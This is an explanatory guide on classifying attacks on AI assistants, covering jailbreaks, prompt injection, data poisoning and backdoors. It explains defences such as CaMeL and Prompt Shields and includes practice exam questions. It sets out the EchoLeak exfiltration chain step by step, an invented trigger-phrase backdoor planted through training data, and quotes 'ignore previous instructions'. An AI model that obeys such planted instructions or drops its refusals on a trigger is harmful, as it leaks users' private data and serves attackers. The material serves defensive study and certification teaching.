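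Suppose a stranger's email tells the bank's assistant to forward a customer's invoice to an outside address. Nothing in the email, the invoice or the assistant's reply concerns weapons, so these classifiers would not flag them. The bank could write its own constitution, since Sharma and colleagues designed the method to accept new rules. But "forwarding an invoice" can't safely go on either list, because the only difference between a harmless request and a harmful one is who made it.

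### CaMeL limits what untrusted data can cause

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) addresses that difference. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* before proposing an extension. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to forward her latest invoice to her accountant, whose address is in an email.

1. A privileged model reads the customer's request, but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program that finds the email, gets the address, finds the invoice and sends it.
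2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

If the email contains a hidden command to forward all her correspondence, the plan doesn't change, because the model that wrote it never receives the command. The command could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also uses labels. A policy can use them to block sending an invoice to any address that came from an email.

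That policy would also block the legitimate request, since the accountant's real address came from an email too. The bank would have to let the customer confirm the address herself. With CaMeL, developers have to write good policies instead of recognising attacks, which is a better problem to have but still a lot of work for an assistant with many tools.

Nikolaou and colleagues want to catch bad plans earlier. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time as the plan runs, so a long task can fail at its last step. Their extension checks the whole plan before anything runs, against rules such as

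Always(send email ⇒ recipient is trusted)

The method ranks sources from most to least trusted: the program's own fixed values, the user, outside tools and the quarantined model. A value computed from several sources takes the rank of the least trusted one. In the invoice plan, the address comes from the quarantined model, so the plan fails the check before the assistant opens any email. The checker then reports the failure to the privileged model, which can try another plan. The method also allows rules about order, such as requiring approval before the assistant isolates a computer from the network. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it considers every path through the program, including some that would never run.

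CaMeL doesn't depend on spotting the attack, so rewording the attack gains the attacker little. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain their models, partly because it avoids fragile matching of suspicious text.

However, CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's own prompt. A customer who uses role-play to get forgery instructions is talking directly to the privileged model, which can answer without making a tool call that a policy could check. Text that a user pastes into the prompt is also trusted, including any command a stranger has hidden in it.

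The warning about labels is therefore right for these two designs. If the bank records the stranger's email as a jailbreak and buys content classifiers, the next email like it will work. The next customer who tries the role-play will still get forgery instructions if the bank records it as a prompt injection and rebuilds the assistant around CaMeL.

### Labels built into products

The labels in commercial detection tools don't always mean what a buyer expects. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, screens text before a language model reads it. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version sorted text into benign, injection and jailbreak. Version 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious.

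Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines "malicious" text as text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions from a developer or user, whether or not it is harmful. A customer who tries to override the system prompt to get help with a history essay therefore counts as malicious. Role-play that never mentions instructions counts as benign. Meta now uses the older terms loosely, and its sample code calculates a "jailbreak score" for a piece of "injected text". Because version 2 has no separate label for injections, a bank that upgraded from version 1 would see its injection count fall to zero even if the attacks hadn't changed.

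Microsoft introduced Prompt Shields in November 2023 as "Jailbreak Risk Detection" and later added a check for indirect attacks. It now distinguishes "user prompt attacks", which are attempts to get past system instructions or safety training, from "document attacks", which are hidden instructions in third-party content. An older Microsoft page, *Prompt shields content filtering*, identifies the attacker as the user in the first type and a third party in the second.

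Prompt Shields separates direct attacks from indirect ones, not jailbreaks from injections. An alert for a user prompt attack could mean either a jailbreak or a direct injection, so the bank's staff still have to read the message. Prompt Shields can check for document attacks in both the user's input and the results that tools return. The stranger's email reaches the assistant through a tool, so the bank needs the check on tool results switched on.

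### How system cards measure the two attacks

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate chapters. The November card also has separate sections for harmlessness and prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

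The jailbreak tests concentrated on cybersecurity. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests, without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working attack from that model alone. It reported ten sessions in which testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, weaker model. In another test, an automated attacker asked 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

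Whether such results count as jailbreaks depends on the definition. SecurityWeek reports in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that Anthropic had already rejected one hacker's claim to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5.

The next table compares three models on plain harmful requests and on two injection tests. Anthropic ran the harmful requests without its production safeguards, so the first column mostly measures safety training. One injection test is a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. In the other, a coding test, an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios made up to 200 attempts at each.

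| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Fixed injection benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Coding attacker: successful attempts | Coding attacker, with injection probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% |

Fable 5.1 was the worst of the three models at handling harmful requests but the best on the injection benchmark, so a bank can't use a model's result on one to predict its result on the other. Results also differed between the two injection tests. Opus 5 failed nearly five times as often as Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark but less than a third as often against the coding attacker.

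The injection tests also showed that content classifiers miss many injections that a defence aimed at injection can stop. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests were running throughout, and when one flagged a request, an older model answered instead. The coding attacker still succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Turning on probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions cut that rate by more than three quarters.

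A system prompt, however, made a large difference to how the model handled harmful requests. With the system prompt on Anthropic's own chat site, which includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so its failures fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. A bank that licenses the bare model and writes a short prompt about card fees shouldn't expect the 99.53% rate.

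Figures from different cards are hard to compare. The Decoder reported a result of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the injection benchmark at the model's release, but September's card lists 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat noted that results for the earlier Opus 4.8 differed by an order of magnitude, with the model doing far worse in a browser than at coding. For Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. The bank's assistant reads email and a document store, so the bank should look first at results for tool use. On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 0.0% for tool use and 4.1% for controlling a computer through its screen.

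### The lethal trifecta at the bank

A design review can identify much of the danger from prompt injection without these figures. The bank's assistant has all three features of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Together, these let an attacker steal data through an agent.

| Ability | Where the assistant gets it | One way to remove it |
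|---|---|---|
| Private data | Customers' accounts and correspondence | Give incoming email to a second assistant with no access to accounts |
| Untrusted content | Incoming email, and pages that partners upload | Use only the bank's own pages when an account is open |
| A way out | The email tool | Send email only to the customer's registered address |

The last change would probably inconvenience customers the least, because they rarely need the assistant to write to anyone else. The stranger's command to forward their correspondence would then fail, however persuasive it was. A list of approved tools alone would not prevent this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the system permits email, an injected prompt can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

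The bank has to look for less obvious ways data could leak. If the assistant can also change a customer's registered address, an injected command could change the address first and then send the correspondence there. If the assistant can put web links in its answers, an injected command could hide account details in a link to the attacker's site, which would receive them when the customer clicked. Saved memory is another gap, because an email read yesterday could plant a note that brings untrusted content into today's session.

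Passing the check doesn't make the assistant safe from injection in general. The shop that planted text to get a favourable summary of a refund dispute didn't need the assistant to send data out, since the harm was the summary itself. Anthropic uses a broader test than Willison and considers any agent exposed if it can read private data and take action for a user. Blocking a customer's card or cancelling her payments would count as taking action. The check also doesn't cover jailbreaks, poisoned weights or extraction.

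### When the label matters less

If the bank installs several controls, the exact name of an attack on its running assistant often matters little, because the same control can stop different kinds of attack. Limiting which addresses the assistant can email stops both a customer who jailbreaks it into sending fraudulent letters and a stranger who injects a command to send them. An output classifier blocks forgery instructions whether the request came from a customer or a planted page. Many user messages are both jailbreaks and injections, and one screening tool can catch them without labelling them as one or the other.

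The big suppliers combine defences this way. Anthropic's coding agent checks incoming tool results for planted instructions and separately checks outgoing tool calls for dangerous actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar combination at Microsoft. Microsoft's defences include Prompt Shields, spotlighting (which marks off untrusted text) and FIDES (which, like CaMeL, controls where information can flow).

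A second layer of defence adds more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their jailbreak probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to a classifier also worked better than adding a second classifier that needed far more compute.

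Attackers also look for what the layers have in common. People who can study a defence and revise their attacks have defeated many published defences against both jailbreaks and injections, including some that had scored well on fixed sets of known attacks. In the coding test, with injection probes on, only 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but repeated attempts produced at least one success in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers would seldom get 200 tries at a scenario they had practised on, and the bank could notice them trying. Still, a control that stops 98% of attempts is a poor reason to give the assistant an unrestricted email tool.

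The objection fails when the attacks affect different parts of the system. A bank could install every runtime control in the table and its model could still have learned a false lost-card number, because none of those controls checks the training chats. The objection also fails after an incident, when the bank has to decide what to repair first. Deleting a page, closing an account and retraining a model are usually jobs for different people, and only one of them may help.

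## Recording an incident that combines several attacks

To assign repairs to the right people, the bank has to know what happened at each stage of an attack. A single label is seldom enough, because it usually describes either how the attacker got in or what damage followed. An incident record can list the two separately.

### Six entries instead of one label

The record has six entries:

1. The attacker's access is what they could already do, such as chat as a customer, send an email or edit a public web page.
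2. The entry point is where the hostile material got into the system, such as the chat window, a retrieved email or a set of training data.
3. The technique is how the material worked once it was there. If the attacker combined several techniques, the record lists them all.
4. Persistence is what remains after the chat ends, and what the bank would have to delete or replace to remove it.
5. The effect is what happened as a result, in plain words. If nobody knows whether the attack succeeded, the entry gives the possible effect and says so.
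6. The identifiers are the frameworks' numbers, each with its edition.

Much of this comes from asking when the attacker acted, what they controlled and what they wanted, but the attack's effect may differ from its aim. For example, a fraudster who wanted account details may have got only a garbled summary.

Identifiers come last because choosing one early can bias the investigation. An engineer who has written "LLM01" will look for a planted command and may stop when she finds one. If two people played different parts in the attack, each gets a separate column. The public dataset *genai incidents* also maps its incidents to several frameworks, though its OWASP numbers come from the 2025 list.

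### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chat messages. The security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

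Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. Microsoft's injection filter misses them because they read like instructions to the employee and never mention an assistant.
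2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. The email is long and covers many workplace topics, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it.
3. The email enters the context beside the employee's private data. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information and puts it into the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but it overlooks a less common way of writing them.
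5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that passes requests on to other sites. The data reaches the attacker's server inside the request.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though she does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

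Microsoft and Ravia between them used five names for this one flaw. Microsoft's three appear in the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers software vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025) reproduces the entry.

| Name | Who used it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | Microsoft, in the title | The effect |
| AI command injection | Microsoft, in the description | The technique, loosely |
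| CWE-74, Injection | Microsoft, as the weakness type | The general kind of fault in the software |
| Indirect prompt injection | Ravia, as the best existing category | The entry point and the technique |
| LLM scope violation | Ravia, as a new term | What the injected text did, which was to make the model use private data that the email's sender had no right to |

All five are defensible, but each leaves out something a repair team needs. "Information disclosure" could also mean that a user had extracted the system prompt. "Indirect prompt injection" would also fit the case of the shop that emailed the bank to get a favourable summary of a refund dispute, in which no data leaked.

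Ravia argues that the field needs narrower terms. He compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data than it has room for. Giving one kind its own name, the stack overflow, helped programmers develop a specific protection against it. Willison (2025), however, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's company sells a defence based on the new category. A record can include "scope violation" under technique, but it should put the standard term first so that readers who don't know the new one can still use the record.

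| Entry | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Access | Could email an employee; had no account with the organisation |
| Entry point | An email that Copilot retrieved from the mailbox |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, with retrieval poisoning to get the email selected. Bypassed the injection filter, the link filter and the browser's list of approved addresses |
| Persistence | The email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot can retrieve it again. Weights unchanged |
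| Effect | Possible theft of anything in Copilot's context. No known exploitation |
| Identifiers | NIST AI 100-2e2025: NISTAML.015, goal privacy. ATLAS 2026.07: AML.T0051.001. OWASP: LLM01:2025, LLM02:2025 and LLM04:2025 |

Listing every bypass matters because the researchers had several working versions of the attack. The first required the employee to click a link. Another sent the data through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and required her to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Both would still have worked if Microsoft had blocked only the Teams route. *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also treats the flaw as a chain of bypasses.

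Ravia gave the OWASP numbers without a year. They fit the 2025 edition, where LLM04 is data and model poisoning, which suits an email written to be retrieved. Respan's comparison of the editions lists LLM04 as denial of service in 2023 and supply chain risks in 2026, neither of which EchoLeak involved.

A plain description of the effect also helps explain severity scores. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft recorded that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affect data integrity, while the database's analysts recorded neither effect.

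### A planted website that becomes a jailbreak

The second case is invented, but researchers have shown its main steps separately. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched off refusals, and a backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training survived later training.

Suppose a fraudster buys an expired web domain that is still on a public list of training pages. He fills the site with text that teaches a model to answer forbidden requests whenever a rare phrase is present. A supplier trains a model on the pages and licenses it to a bank. The bank tests the model and finds nothing wrong. A year later, someone posts the phrase on a forum. A customer who has never heard of the fraudster tries it on the bank's assistant and gets instructions for forging proof of address.

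| Entry | The fraudster | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Controlled a website on the training list | Had an ordinary account with the bank |
| Entry point | The supplier's pre-training data | The chat window |
| Technique | Data poisoning that plants a backdoor | Jailbreak using the planted trigger |
| Persistence | In the weights of every copy of the model, even if the website disappears | Nothing new remains after the chat |
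| Effect | The model stops refusing when the phrase is present | One customer received forgery instructions |
| Identifiers | NIST AI 100-2e2025: NISTAML.023, goal integrity. ATLAS 2026.07: AML.T0020. OWASP: LLM05:2026 | NIST AI 100-2e2025: glossary, no attack identifier, goal misuse (NISTAML.04). ATLAS 2026.07: AML.T0054. OWASP: nearest entry LLM01:2026 |

If the bank recorded only "jailbreak", it might close the customer's account but leave the phrase working for everyone else. If it recorded only "data poisoning", it might ask the supplier for a new model and do nothing while it waited weeks for one. If the bank fills in both columns, it can block the phrase the same day and replace the model later.

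The customer's part isn't a prompt injection in NIST's sense, because the phrase doesn't rely on anyone else's authority and would work without a system prompt.

On the first day, the bank would know much less than the table shows. Its engineers would see an odd phrase followed by a forbidden answer, so they could fill in most of the second column, but they should write "unknown" under persistence. If the phrase then did not work on a comparable clean model, they could start the first column with "backdoor, origin unknown". They would have to leave the fraudster's access and entry point blank until the supplier found his pages in its training data, which might never happen.

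Each version of the record and each event in it need a date. The fraudster tampered with the data before the bank signed its contract, which could matter when the bank and the supplier argue about who pays.

### Weakness types and bug bounties

A CVE entry can also have a weakness type from CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The type is supposed to describe the fault in the product, but the names used in AI security mostly describe what an attacker does. In its notes on the April 2026 version of *CWE VIEW*, which covers AI-related weaknesses, MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit.

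CWE-1427 is the obvious weakness type for prompt injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from developers' instructions. But MITRE's *CWE-1427* advises that another type may be needed for a jailbreak, or for a product that used third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, as can happen with indirect prompt injection.

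Microsoft therefore had some reason to choose the more general CWE-74 for EchoLeak, although CWE-1427 had existed for seven months. The choice is still debatable because the longer description of CWE-1427 discusses retrieved documents and other outside sources. CWE-1426, which covers failures to check a generative model's output, would suit the step where Copilot let the link through.

A CVE entry can list more than one type. In November 2026, Amazon gave a flaw in its Kiro Web coding service both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the type for injected operating-system commands. An analyst searching for either type would find the entry.

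The fault in the constructed case is harder to classify because none of the four AI-specific weaknesses in the April version of CWE covers the supplier's failure to check its training data. MITRE added 16 weaknesses in October, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), so an analyst should check the current version, CWE 5.0, before using a general type.

Counting CVE entries by weakness type gives a poor estimate of how common prompt injection is. In early December 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 32 entries under CWE-1427. EchoLeak's entry doesn't have that type, and at least one of the 32 has nothing to do with prompts: an IBM operating system flaw that lets an attacker run code with administrator privileges. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a similar flaw in a Johnson Controls installer,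 which can load an attacker's file in place of the real one. Both would fit CWE-427, the type for programs that search for files in unsafe places, so the extra 1 in these entries is probably a typo.

Labels can also affect whether a company pays for a report. Bug bounty programmes reward outsiders who find flaws, but each programme decides which flaws it covers. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, for example, would not have covered a report of stolen email, however serious the theft. Someone reporting a flaw should check the programme's current rules and describe the access, technique and effect separately, so that the company can judge the report even if it defines the attack types differently.

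### Why OWASP ranks prompt injection first despite few incidents

For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that OWASP built classifiers to read the incidents, and that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on raw incidents alone.

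OWASP says the low count "understates the risk" because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Defences can reduce the number of successes, as Anthropic's probes did in its coding test. But the low count is not itself evidence for OWASP's explanation, since a high count would also have suggested that injection was dangerous. To support the explanation, someone would need to show that injections succeed more often in real systems with weaker defences.

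Another possible explanation is that databases describe incidents by their effects or by faults in the code, which makes the injections among them hard to identify. For example, anyone sorting by title would count EchoLeak as information disclosure.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related software. The advisories had fields for recording faults such as code injection, but none to show that a model was involved. Two researchers read 100 of the advisories and labelled them with OWASP's 2025 categories, using more than one where necessary.

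Prompt injection appeared in 18 of the 100 advisories, third behind supply chain risks (44) and excessive agency (20). Thirty-seven advisories needed more than one label. With a sample of 100, the true share of prompt injection could plausibly be from about 12% to 27%, but even 12% would be a substantial share.

The comparison with OWASP's count is rough. Shifat and colleagues studied open-source software, whereas OWASP's incidents also included harm from AI systems in use, much of it misinformation. OWASP classified incidents by reading the records instead of relying on their existing labels, so a wrong weakness type would not necessarily have led to a wrong classification.

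However, the classifiers could use only what the records contained. EchoLeak's CVE description is a single sentence that mentions both injection and disclosure. If the classifiers had to pick one category per incident, they could reasonably have put EchoLeak under either, and the prompt injection count would have left out some incidents that also involved other risks. Some entries do name the technique. One from November 2026, for a monitoring tool called REMS, has "Prompt Injection" in its title, although the effect was to reveal the system prompt.

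Labelling probably accounts for part of the low count, but nobody has measured how much. OWASP could find out by having people reread a random sample of the 6,639 incidents and record the technique and the effect separately. If they found many more injections, the databases' descriptions would explain much of the low count. If they found few, successful injections would be rare in the public record for some other reason, which could be good defences, few attempts or victims not reporting them.

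## Answering exam questions on these terms

An incident record can list several terms for one attack, but a multiple-choice question usually accepts only one. The correct term can depend on who wrote the exam, so a candidate should read the exam's published objectives before memorising definitions.

### What CompTIA and AWS list

CompTIA, an organisation that certifies IT workers, offers a certification for security staff called SecAI+. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam's weight (CompTIA, 2025). Objective 2.6 covers scenarios in which the candidate analyses evidence of an attack and suggests controls. It has 21 entries under "Attacks", although some, such as hallucinations and overreliance, need no attacker.

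The exam objectives list prompt injection and jailbreaking separately. They divide poisoning into model poisoning and data poisoning, and they list copying a model as "model theft". They also list "circumventing AI guardrails", which most people would call jailbreaking. The objectives don't define any of these terms. If a question offers both jailbreaking and circumventing guardrails, the most likely distinction is that jailbreaking gets past the model's own refusals, while circumvention gets past a filter placed around the model.

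Objective 2.1 names two OWASP lists, one for language models and one for machine learning in general, as well as MITRE ATLAS and MIT's catalogue of AI risks. It doesn't specify editions, but "model theft" and "model denial of service" are headings from OWASP's 2023 list for language models. A candidate who has learned only the 2026 headings may not find "unbounded consumption" among the options. NIST appears only in a compliance objective, which refers to its AI Risk Management Framework, not its taxonomy of attacks.

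The AWS Certified AI Practitioner exam, from Amazon's cloud computing business, is for people who use AI but don't necessarily build it. Version 1.4 of the exam guide lists "exposure, poisoning, hijacking, jailbreaking" as risks of prompt engineering, the practice of writing effective prompts. It lists prompt injection separately, under security. The guide names international standards for compliance but doesn't mention OWASP's lists or NIST's taxonomy.

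Version 1.4 of the guide is older than version 1.1, despite its higher number. Chen (2026), in *AWS AI Practitioner Bedrock, RAG and Responsible AI Guide 2026*, reports that AWS published version 1.1 on 30 April 2026, with new topics such as agents and distillation. The revised guide probably still includes the four risks, since the study notes *Applications of Foundation Models* cover all four alongside some of the newer topics. That is weak evidence, so candidates should check Task 3.2 in the current guide.

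| Attack | CompTIA SecAI+ | AWS AI Practitioner, guide 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Jailbreaking; circumventing AI guardrails | Jailbreaking |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Hijacking; prompt injection |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Backdoor | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model extraction | Model theft | Not listed |
| Training data extraction | Nearest: sensitive information disclosure | Nearest: exposure |
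| Prompt extraction | Nearest: sensitive information disclosure | Exposure |

Both organisations warn that their lists are incomplete, so a term marked "not listed" can still come up. ISACA's AAISM and the IAPP's AIGP, two certifications aimed more at managers and governance staff, have their own syllabuses, which candidates should check for the same seven attacks.

### What AWS might mean by "poisoning"

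Study guides give two definitions of "poisoning" in the AWS list. *Risks and Limitations of Prompt Engineering* defines it as putting malicious or biased data into a model's training set. *Choose Effective Prompt Engineering Techniques* defines it as bad content in the context, for example in a document store, and *Applications of Foundation Models* also places it in retrieved documents. The second meaning suits a list of prompting risks better, since the wording of a prompt doesn't affect the training data.

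Despite the disagreement, if the options are the four words in the AWS list, "poisoning" is the best answer for false information planted in either place. A retrieved document that contains a command is harder to classify, because *Applications of Foundation Models* would call it poisoning and *Choose Effective Prompt Engineering Techniques* would call it hijacking. "Hijacking" is the safer choice because the command works by overriding someone's instructions.

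The AWS exam includes matching questions, in which the candidate pairs each term with a description and has to get every pair right. Anyone who swaps "hijacking" and "poisoning" loses the whole question, even if they match "exposure" and "jailbreaking" correctly.

If a question asks who must prevent prompt injection in an application built on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, the answer is the customer. AWS's *Prompt injection security* gives the customer this responsibility and compares the attack to SQL injection.

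### Eliminating options

Most scenario questions give way to four checks, in this order:

1. Find out what the question wants. It may be the attack, the way in, the result or the best control, and a correct term for one of these is a wrong answer for another.
2. Find when the attacker acted. If it was before or during training, cross out jailbreaking, prompt injection and model extraction. If the model was already in use, cross out data poisoning, unless the syllabus extends it to retrieved documents.
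3. Find what the attacker could write or change. If it was only their own messages, cross out indirect prompt injection. If it was a web page or an email that the model read for somebody else, cross out direct prompt injection and, in most cases, jailbreaking.
4. Find what the attacker gained. Forbidden text points to a jailbreak, and an action the developer never wanted points to an injection. A copy of the model points to extraction.

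Suppose a stranger leaves a comment on the bank's public forum. The bank's assistant reads it while helping a customer and cancels her standing order. The options are data poisoning, jailbreaking, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. The assistant read the comment while in use, which rules out data poisoning. The stranger wasn't the one using the assistant, which rules out jailbreaking and direct injection. Only indirect injection is left, so the candidate doesn't need the last check.

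If a scenario has two attackers, the checks have to follow whichever person the question is about.

Ruling out only some of the wrong options still helps. AWS doesn't penalise wrong answers, so crossing out two of four options raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. The exam also includes 15 unscored trial questions. Candidates can't identify them, but a baffling question may be one, so it isn't worth spending ten minutes on.

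SecAI+ candidates also have to choose controls. CompTIA's objective lists eight, and several fit one attack much better than the others. Data integrity controls suit poisoned training data, rate limiting suits model theft through queries, and least privilege limits what an injected command can do. A prompt firewall, which screens text before it reaches the model, suits jailbreaks and injections. Encryption protects a stolen model file, but it doesn't stop a customer from copying the model through queries it is supposed to answer, so it is a tempting wrong answer for that kind of theft.

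### Clue words that decide and clue words that mislead

The most useful clues give a time, a source or a thing taken.

| Clue | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "After the next round of fine-tuning" | Data poisoning, if the attacker supplied some of the data |
| "While summarising a web page" or "when it read the email" | Indirect prompt injection, if the text contains a command |
| "Only when the message contains a certain phrase" | A backdoor, if someone planted the behaviour |
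| "Refused at first, then complied" | A jailbreak |
| "Thousands of queries" and "a competing model" | Model extraction |
| "Word for word" | Training data extraction or prompt extraction, depending on where the text was stored |
| "Whether a patient's record was used" | Membership inference |

The phrase "malicious prompt" is much less helpful, because jailbreaks, direct injections and attempts to extract the system prompt all involve malicious prompts. The candidate still has to work out who wrote the prompt and what they wanted.

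When a question mentions a "poisoned document", the verb nearby usually shows where the document was. "Trained" points to a training set, and "retrieved" points to a document store used by a running assistant. If the document was retrieved, the next thing to look for is a command in it.

"Steals the model's data" can mean at least three things: stealing the text the model learned from, the numbers that make up the model (its weights), or a document in its context. It helps to replace "data" with the actual object in the scenario, such as "patients' letters" or "the weights", before choosing the term.

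"Ignore previous instructions" usually signals prompt injection, but it doesn't show whether the injection is direct or indirect, because the words could be in the user's message or on a web page. Chen's guide presents "distillation" as a way to cut costs, and on the AWS exam it is more likely to be the right answer to a question about costs than to one about theft. The word still sounds like theft to anyone who has followed the dispute between American and Chinese companies.

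Official wording can mislead too. *AI Insights Prompt Risks*, UK government guidance, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to reach a model's internal workings and prompt injection as manipulating its output. A candidate who learned that distinction could mistake model extraction for a jailbreak. They could also fail to recognize role-play that gets a model to write forgery instructions as a jailbreak, because it doesn't reveal anything about the model's internal workings.

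### Six practice questions with settled answers

These questions and the two after them are original, and they use new scenarios because the exam will too. Collections of leaked exam questions are a bad alternative, and CompTIA revokes the certifications of candidates who use them.

**Question 1.** A travel site's assistant reads hotels' web pages to answer customers. One hotel adds white text to its page telling any assistant to say that nearby hotels are closed. When a customer asks for a comparison, the assistant tells her the nearby hotels are closed. What kind of attack is this?

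- A. Data poisoning
- B. Jailbreaking
- C. Indirect prompt injection
- D. Model inversion

The answer is C because the assistant read the hotel's command while answering a customer. Data poisoning is the closest wrong option because the hotel planted the text, but nobody trained the model on it.

**Question 2.** A public chatbot refuses to tell a user how to forge a prescription. The user repeats the request in a little-used language and gets full instructions. What kind of attack is this?

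- A. Jailbreaking
- B. Prompt extraction
- C. Indirect prompt injection
- D. Model theft

The answer is A, because the chatbot first refused and then produced the forbidden text. C is wrong because the user wrote every word himself. The answer would be less clear-cut if direct prompt injection were also an option, though the user doesn't claim anyone else's authority in the request.

**Question 3.** A hospital group fine-tunes a model on notes from its clinics. An employee adds a rare code to 300 notes that wrongly say the patient needs no follow-up. The finished model passes its tests but advises against follow-up whenever a note contains the code. Which term describes the model's behaviour?

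- A. Jailbreak
- B. Data poisoning
- C. Membership inference
- D. Backdoor

The answer is D, and the clue is "whenever a note contains the code". B describes what the employee did, but the question is about the result. B would be correct if the question were about how she attacked the model. It would also be the more likely answer on SecAI+, which doesn't list backdoors.

**Question 4.** A user keeps prompting an insurer's chatbot until it repeats other customers' letters word for word. Engineers disconnect the document store, clear the saved memory and start a new session, and the same prompts still produce the letters. What attack did the user carry out?

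- A. Model extraction
- B. Training data extraction
- C. Prompt extraction
- D. Data poisoning

The answer is B because, with the store and the memory gone, the letters can only be coming from the weights. C is the closest alternative, since it covers retrieved documents as well as system prompts, but it applies only if the letters are in the context. A is wrong because the user has some letters but no copy of the model, though someone who reads the case as "stealing the model's data" might choose it.

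**Question 5.** A company sells access to its translation model. One customer sends 200,000 varied sentences a day for a month, then launches a cheaper service that makes the same unusual mistakes. Which control would have hindered this most directly?

- A. Encrypting the stored weights
- B. Rate limiting
- C. Least privilege for the model's tools
- D. Integrity checks on the training data

The answer is B, because the customer needed a very large number of responses. A is wrong because it protects a file that this customer never touched, though it sounds right for a stolen model.

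**Question 6.** A furniture shop's system prompt tells its assistant to discuss only furniture. A shopper types that those instructions are cancelled and asks for a limerick about cats. The assistant writes it. Which prompting risk in the AWS list is this?

- A. Exposure
- B. Poisoning
- C. Hijacking
- D. Jailbreaking

The answer is C because the shopper's text replaced the developer's instruction. D is wrong because both sets of study notes that explain the four terms define jailbreaking as getting past safety rules, and no safety rule forbids limericks. D would be easier to defend under NIST's glossary, but the AWS guide doesn't use that glossary.

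### Two questions that depend on the framework

If a question names NIST or OWASP, that framework's definitions apply. Otherwise, the exam's own list of terms takes priority, even where it differs from a framework the exam objectives recommend. For example, CompTIA refers SecAI+ candidates to OWASP but lists jailbreaking as a separate entry, which OWASP does not.

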